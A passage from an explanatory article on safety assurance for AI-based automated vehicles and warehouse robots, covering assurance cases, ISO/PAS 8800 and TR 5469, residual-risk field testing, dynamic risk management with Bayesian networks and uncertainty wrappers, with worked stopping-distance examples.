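### Weak points and field monitoring

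Kläs, Adler and colleagues write that a critic could challenge both parts of their 2021 argument: the ALARP claim, because engineers do not yet know enough about which measures work for AI and how best to combine them, and the claim about the target, because there is little practical experience or empirical evidence to support it. They propose collecting data during operation and using it to strengthen the argument.

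Safety performance indicators are measurements that show whether the claims and assumptions in an assurance case hold after release. For example, if the argument relies on a certain situation being rare, the manufacturer counts how often it occurs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a method for updating confidence in a safety argument during operation. Adler and Kläs are more cautious about putting a number on such confidence, and cite research that found no plausible justification for using the available techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy.

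Field monitoring helps later versions more than the first release, which has no field data yet. It also requires a way to notice errors. A transporter that misreads a gesture will not record the mistake unless another sensor, a near miss or a person reveals it.

Certifiers also need more expertise to assess an assurance case than to work through a checklist, because they have to judge whether the argument is sound. They can no longer say that they are responsible only for compliance with a standard and not for the safety of the system.

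Adler and Kläs discussed the idea with people from industry, accident insurers and standards committees at a workshop of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. One problem was that auditors may reach different verdicts on the same assurance case. Suppliers may also have to reveal trade secrets, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) addresses part of the skills problem with a framework for producing the evidence in Python and Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists already use.

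In the abstract of the talk *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler calls assurance cases promising. But he considers it still unclear how to certify that a system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

### Advice to regulators and the new standards

ExamAI recommended that governments create experimental spaces where developers can try out assurance cases, support work on standards, and help the safety and AI communities adopt a common culture. Adler and Kläs add that regulators could specify the first reasoning steps of an assurance case and make the resulting high-level claims legal requirements.

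In their article for KAN, they advise against regulating lower-level details. A valid safety argument for some products may not need a particular technical measure, and requiring it could restrict the design or cause needless expense. The European Commission's rule that a car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian is compatible with this advice because it specifies an outcome and lets the manufacturer choose the technology. But when regulators specify fewer details, more depends on the auditor's judgement, which was one of the worries at the workshop.

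ISO took a similar approach in ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. According to the document, AI has so many applications and changes so quickly that detailed requirements ensuring an acceptably low risk are impossible. It therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument specific to each project. It covers quantitative targets, qualitative arguments, field data and the periodic re-evaluation of the argument. According to Hawkins, developers must also argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective. This shows where knowledge about AI measures is missing but does not supply it.

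ISO/PAS 8800 does not give a value for N either. Werling and colleagues criticise it for assuming that engineers have already translated the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. In his example, Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. He describes the factors that engineers must consider to get from one to the other, but does not show the calculation.

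ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions for all industries, also moved closer to Adler's position. In 2022, he and Kläs thought the draft was heading towards a rule-based approach. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the final text, which combines rules with argument. Developers can apply existing standards to some AI technology, need additional methods for other kinds, and have no known adequate methods for the rest. They are to embed their criteria for accepting individual methods in an overall argument, such as an assurance case, which has to show that these criteria are consistent with a general risk acceptance criterion. The technical report gives the same four examples of a general criterion as the 2021 proposal. Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems*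 (2024) states that results from LOPAAS, a research project Adler managed for the institute, went into TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI reports that experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. The German standards institute DIN's entry for the requirements part, *Artificial intelligence*, lists processes, methods, techniques and architectures among its subjects but does not mention assurance cases. The examples part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

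## Unknown hazardous scenarios and risk assessed while driving

A test plan can only include scenarios that someone has thought of. Automated vehicles drive in a practically open world, as Nolte and colleagues point out, so some risk always remains. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Adler and his colleagues also want the vehicle to assess the risk of its situation while it drives.

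### Searching for the unknown on the road

ISO recommends obtaining this evidence by exploring real traffic for new scenarios and running a test fleet over long periods. If the routes are representative, the fleet meets unknown scenarios about as often as customers will. Engineers can then estimate how often the vehicle behaves dangerously without knowing all the causes in advance. After release, the manufacturer has to check in the field whether the estimate was accurate.

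In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues from TU Darmstadt and the supplier Continental examine how much driving this takes. They use ISO's example of an automatic emergency brake, which might brake hard for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. On average, the brake may intervene wrongly at most once in the resulting distance. To show that the brake meets this limit, the test fleet must drive a certain distance without a single wrong intervention. Engineers calculate that distance in the same way as for the transporter's error-free test, using kilometres instead of encounters.

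If the acceptable rate were one wrong intervention per million kilometres, showing with 99% confidence that a vehicle meets it would require driving 4.6 million kilometres. ISO prescribes no confidence level, and its example uses only 67%, which would require 1.1 million. Betschinske and colleagues say the first distance is 4.6 times the second, slightly more than the calculated 4.2.

For a vehicle without a driver, such tests become impractical. A manufacturer would need 46 million hours of driving without a death to show with 99% confidence that its vehicles cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the European Commission's indicative value. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total. A single death would fail the test, and the manufacturer might have to change the system and start again.

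Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of reducing the effort. One is to count a more frequent event that precedes the dangerous one. For example, the car may brake needlessly after wrongly predicting a collision, but only some wrong predictions lead to braking. Another is to measure how close the vehicle comes to colliding and extrapolate from near misses to accidents. In studies they review, these estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Manufacturers can also replay old recordings through new software, although the recordings may no longer fit if the sensors change.

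The authors find substantial shortcomings in these approaches and conclude that none fully replaces field testing. A near miss in real traffic can expose a cause nobody considered, whereas a simulation contains only what its developers put into it. Statistics can at least indicate how much a fleet may have missed. If a type of scenario occurs at random once every 100,000 kilometres on average, the fleet has a 37% chance of not having met it after 100,000 kilometres and a 1% chance after 460,000.

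### Monitor, assess, act

Field testing estimates how often a vehicle will encounter hazardous scenarios, but it does not help the vehicle handle them. Feth, Adler and Schneider (2018) argue in *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* that systems in changing and unknown contexts must assess and manage their own risk. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) develop this into a general scheme in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*. Adler is one of its four authors, all from IESE.

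The system monitors its surroundings and its own condition. It assesses the risk of the current situation and of possible actions. It also assesses what it can currently do, which may be less than usual if the road is wet or fog has reduced the camera's range. It then chooses an action, carries it out and starts again.

IESE assesses capabilities using conditional safety certificates. Engineers determine before release which safety guarantees a system can give under which conditions, and during operation the system only checks which conditions hold. Schneider and colleagues describe a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of a tractor from another manufacturer. The baler's maker cannot know every tractor in advance, but the baler can read the tractor's guarantees and limit the speed accordingly.

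Dynamic risk management is mainly meant to improve performance. It would replace the worst-case assumptions in today's safety concepts with an estimate based on the current situation. Adler told Fraunhofer, his institute's parent organisation, in 2023 that assuming the worst case slows vehicles down. He added that correctly assessing several risks at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right, is also hard.

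### Estimating what a pedestrian will do

A Bayesian network, a diagram of factors that influence one another with probabilities for each influence, can provide this estimate. In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) propose such networks for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, so that the car can use knowledge about its surroundings as people do. The factors can include the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to one another.

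This example uses invented figures. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb. One in five people who want to cross steps out without looking, and nobody else steps out. If a bus is about to leave from the stop opposite, half the people at the kerb want to cross, so the chance that the pedestrian steps out is 1/2 × 1/5, or 1 in 10. If the pedestrian is unloading a van, the chance of wanting to cross is only 1 in 2,000, so the chance of stepping out is 1 in 10,000.

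The car is 15 metres away, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². In the worst case, the pedestrian steps out at this moment, so the car must be able to stop within 15 metres:

0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 7) = 15

This gives a maximum speed v of 11.4 m/s, or about 41 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would need almost 21 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h.

Suppose the limit on collision risk is 1 in 1,000 per pedestrian. The car then has to slow to 41 km/h for the person near the bus stop but may pass the person with the van at 50 km/h. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, it has to slow down for both. Someone has to set this limit, because the network only supplies the estimate.

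A limit of 1 in 1,000 per pedestrian would be far too lax. A car that passed ten people like the one with the van every hour at 50 km/h would hit one of them about every 100 hours. If one in 20 of these collisions were fatal, the rate of deaths would be 5,000 times the Commission's indicative value. To meet that value, the risk could be at most 1 in 5 million per pedestrian, even if the car caused no other deaths. Engineers would need to observe millions of pedestrians to check whether a network can identify risks that small.

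### How far to trust the camera

The estimate also depends on whether the car has perceived the situation correctly. IESE's uncertainty wrapper is software that estimates how likely an AI model's current output is to be wrong, without examining the inside of the model. It registers conditions such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and a decision tree uses them to sort images into groups with similar error rates. Developers count the errors in each group on separate data and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. Another part of the wrapper checks for use outside the intended scope, for example with GPS.

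Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a version of the uncertainty wrapper that uses successive images of the same traffic sign. They took 1,307 image series from a German dataset and added nine kinds of defect, including rain, haze and backlight, in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. The recogniser misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

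The experiment also showed that treating successive images as independent and multiplying their uncertainties made the estimates highly overconfident. The images may not be independent, because the same dirt on the lens can spoil them all.

An error probability of 0.72% means about one error in 140 cases, which is too many for a safety function that relies on this result alone. The researchers also knew all nine defects in advance and kept every image within the intended scope, so their test does not show how the wrapper would perform under unforeseen conditions.

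Groß, Adler and colleagues examine what a vehicle should do with such an estimate in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022). Their simplest solution is a supervisor that passes on a perceived value if its uncertainty is below a limit and otherwise substitutes the worst case. In their example, one vehicle follows another at 60 to 80 km/h. The vehicle in front can brake harder if it has more grip, so the follower drives too close if it underestimates that grip.

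In a simulation with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the required gap averaged 14.7 metres assuming worst-case grip. The simple supervisor reduced it to 12.6 metres. The best variant reduced it to 10.4 metres, or by 29%, because it used the whole range of possible grip values and allowed more uncertainty while a driver was supervising. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the saving was only 13%. The simulation did not use a real grip sensor. The authors assumed both the accuracy of the grip estimates and the limits, which were one in 100,000 with supervision and one in a million without.

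*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) criticises these patterns as circular, because engineers need assured perception to assure values that themselves come from perception.

### LOPAAS and the warehouse

From 2021 to 2024, IESE worked on these methods in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems) with the University of York and its sister institute for cognitive systems, Fraunhofer IKS. IESE worked on dynamic risk management, IKS on trustworthy AI-based perception, and York on safety arguments. The project partly funded the traffic sign experiment, which produced measured results, though on artificially altered images.

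When LOPAAS ended, Fraunhofer IESE announced that the partners had built a reference safety architecture. It quoted Adler as saying that vehicles could now react flexibly and safely to unexpected events, such as a sudden obstacle, but it gave no measurements from traffic to support this. According to the institute, the work on uncertainty also contributed to DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification published in January 2024.

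The work with Hitachi concerned mobile robots in warehouses. Conventional safety concepts keep robots and people apart, or stop a robot whenever its path crosses a danger area drawn around a worker using worst-case assumptions. In *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency*, Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) propose that the robot assess the actual risk instead. For example, it could use a worker's current task to estimate whether that person is likely to walk into its path. Fraunhofer IESE evaluated the concept in a simulation and reports a predicted 20% reduction in the robots' movement time where people and robots move in similar directions.

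Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes a separate study with Hitachi, in which sensors mounted in the building told forklifts whether anyone was approaching a blind corner. In simulation, forklifts that could benefit from the sensors crossed in about 30% less time on average and avoided all collisions. However, the virtual workers followed preset paths, so the study provides little evidence about safety around people who behave unexpectedly. Adler told Fraunhofer in 2023 that dynamic risk management works very well in simple environments such as warehouses. He also announced that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it, which is not evidence of how it performs in operation.

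Fraunhofer IESE has since worked on what happens when a system moves to a new environment. In *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hillen and Reich present a prototype that links features of the environment to safety requirements. If a company wants to send a warehouse vehicle onto public roads, the software identifies which requirements its engineers need to re-examine.

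Other groups are working on risk assessment during operation. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose in *DEV* continuously adjusting the level of driving automation to the current risk, taking the driver's involvement into account. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) assess the risk to people who work beside robots in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*.

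### Artificial morality

The limit in the kerb example is partly an ethical matter. In the abstract of his talk *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("Artificial morality in dynamic risk management"), published by the German association SafeTRANS, Adler describes the question of which behaviour is still safe in a given situation as ethical. In a conventional system, engineers program the answer, or the question never arises because the system only follows a person's instructions. An autonomous system often meets too many situations for engineers to decide each one separately. It therefore needs a way of choosing measures that reduce risks, balance them against one another and achieve an acceptable relation between risk and benefit. Adler regards this as part of the system's "artificial morality".

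Adler distinguishes the case of a pedestrian at the kerb, where nobody has to come to harm, from the much-discussed dilemmas in which a car can only choose whom to hit. Driving 50 metres at 41 instead of 50 km/h delays the passengers by about 0.8 seconds and spares the pedestrian a small risk. The passengers benefit from the higher speed, while the pedestrian bears most of the risk. ALARP seems to favour slowing down because the delay is so short, but a car that slows for everyone on the pavement may take much longer to cross a city. Adler calls for research into methods for aligning such decisions with individual and social values. In the abstract, he does not propose how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

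*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) connects driving decisions directly to quantitative acceptance criteria, such as maximum rates of accidents, injuries and deaths. The framework derives constraints on the car's decisions from the car's capabilities, the external conditions and statistics on other road users' behaviour. Engineers can also use it to assess statistically whether the car's resulting behaviour meets the criteria. The paper demonstrates the framework in a simulation in which a pedestrian may step into the road and a vehicle behind may run into the braking car, so braking for the pedestrian can shift risk onto others.

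This lets engineers relate the limit at the kerb to the total harm that society accepts, which IESE's scheme does not do. Society still has to decide on that total, and the statistics cover only recorded events.

### A factor missing from the risk model

The main objection to dynamic risk management is that the risk model may miss the same things as the driving function. In Schneider and colleagues' architecture, both get their input from perception. If low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera and no other sensor detects them, the driving function treats the road as empty and the risk model leaves the pedestrian out of its assessment. The wrapper can warn of this only if it detects the glare.

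The seriousness of the objection depends on what is unknown. A network that contains a departing bus, dusk and a wet road, along with their effects, can still estimate the risk when all three occur together, even if nobody has ever tested that combination. But if its developers never considered that a child might run after a ball, a ball rolling into the road will not change the estimate. A detector for unusual inputs may not help, since a ball on a road need not look unusual.

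Adler has not claimed to have solved this problem. In the 2020 abstract, he left the certification of situation understanding open and described situation-aware risk assessment and uncertainty monitoring only as promising approaches. In 2024, he and his co-authors still listed two unsolved challenges: identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into a criterion that separates safe situations from unsafe ones.

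Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a conventionally engineered "last layer of defense", which has to ensure safety if parts of the risk management are less reliable. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a similar structure. A Bayesian network predicts the behaviour of another road user, a planner satisfies its safety constraints with a chosen probability, and an emergency braking assistant deals with violations.

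At the kerb, however, emergency braking cannot fully make up for a wrong estimate. If the risk model has allowed the car to drive at 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out, the car still hits them at about 32 km/h. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to keep the 41 km/h limit and let the risk model only reduce the speed further. A factor missing from the model would then make the car no more dangerous than it was without the model, but the car could never exceed the limit, and IESE developed the method to allow higher speeds. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar et al., 2024) classifies approaches by this tension between usefulness and assurability, and identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in making systems more useful.
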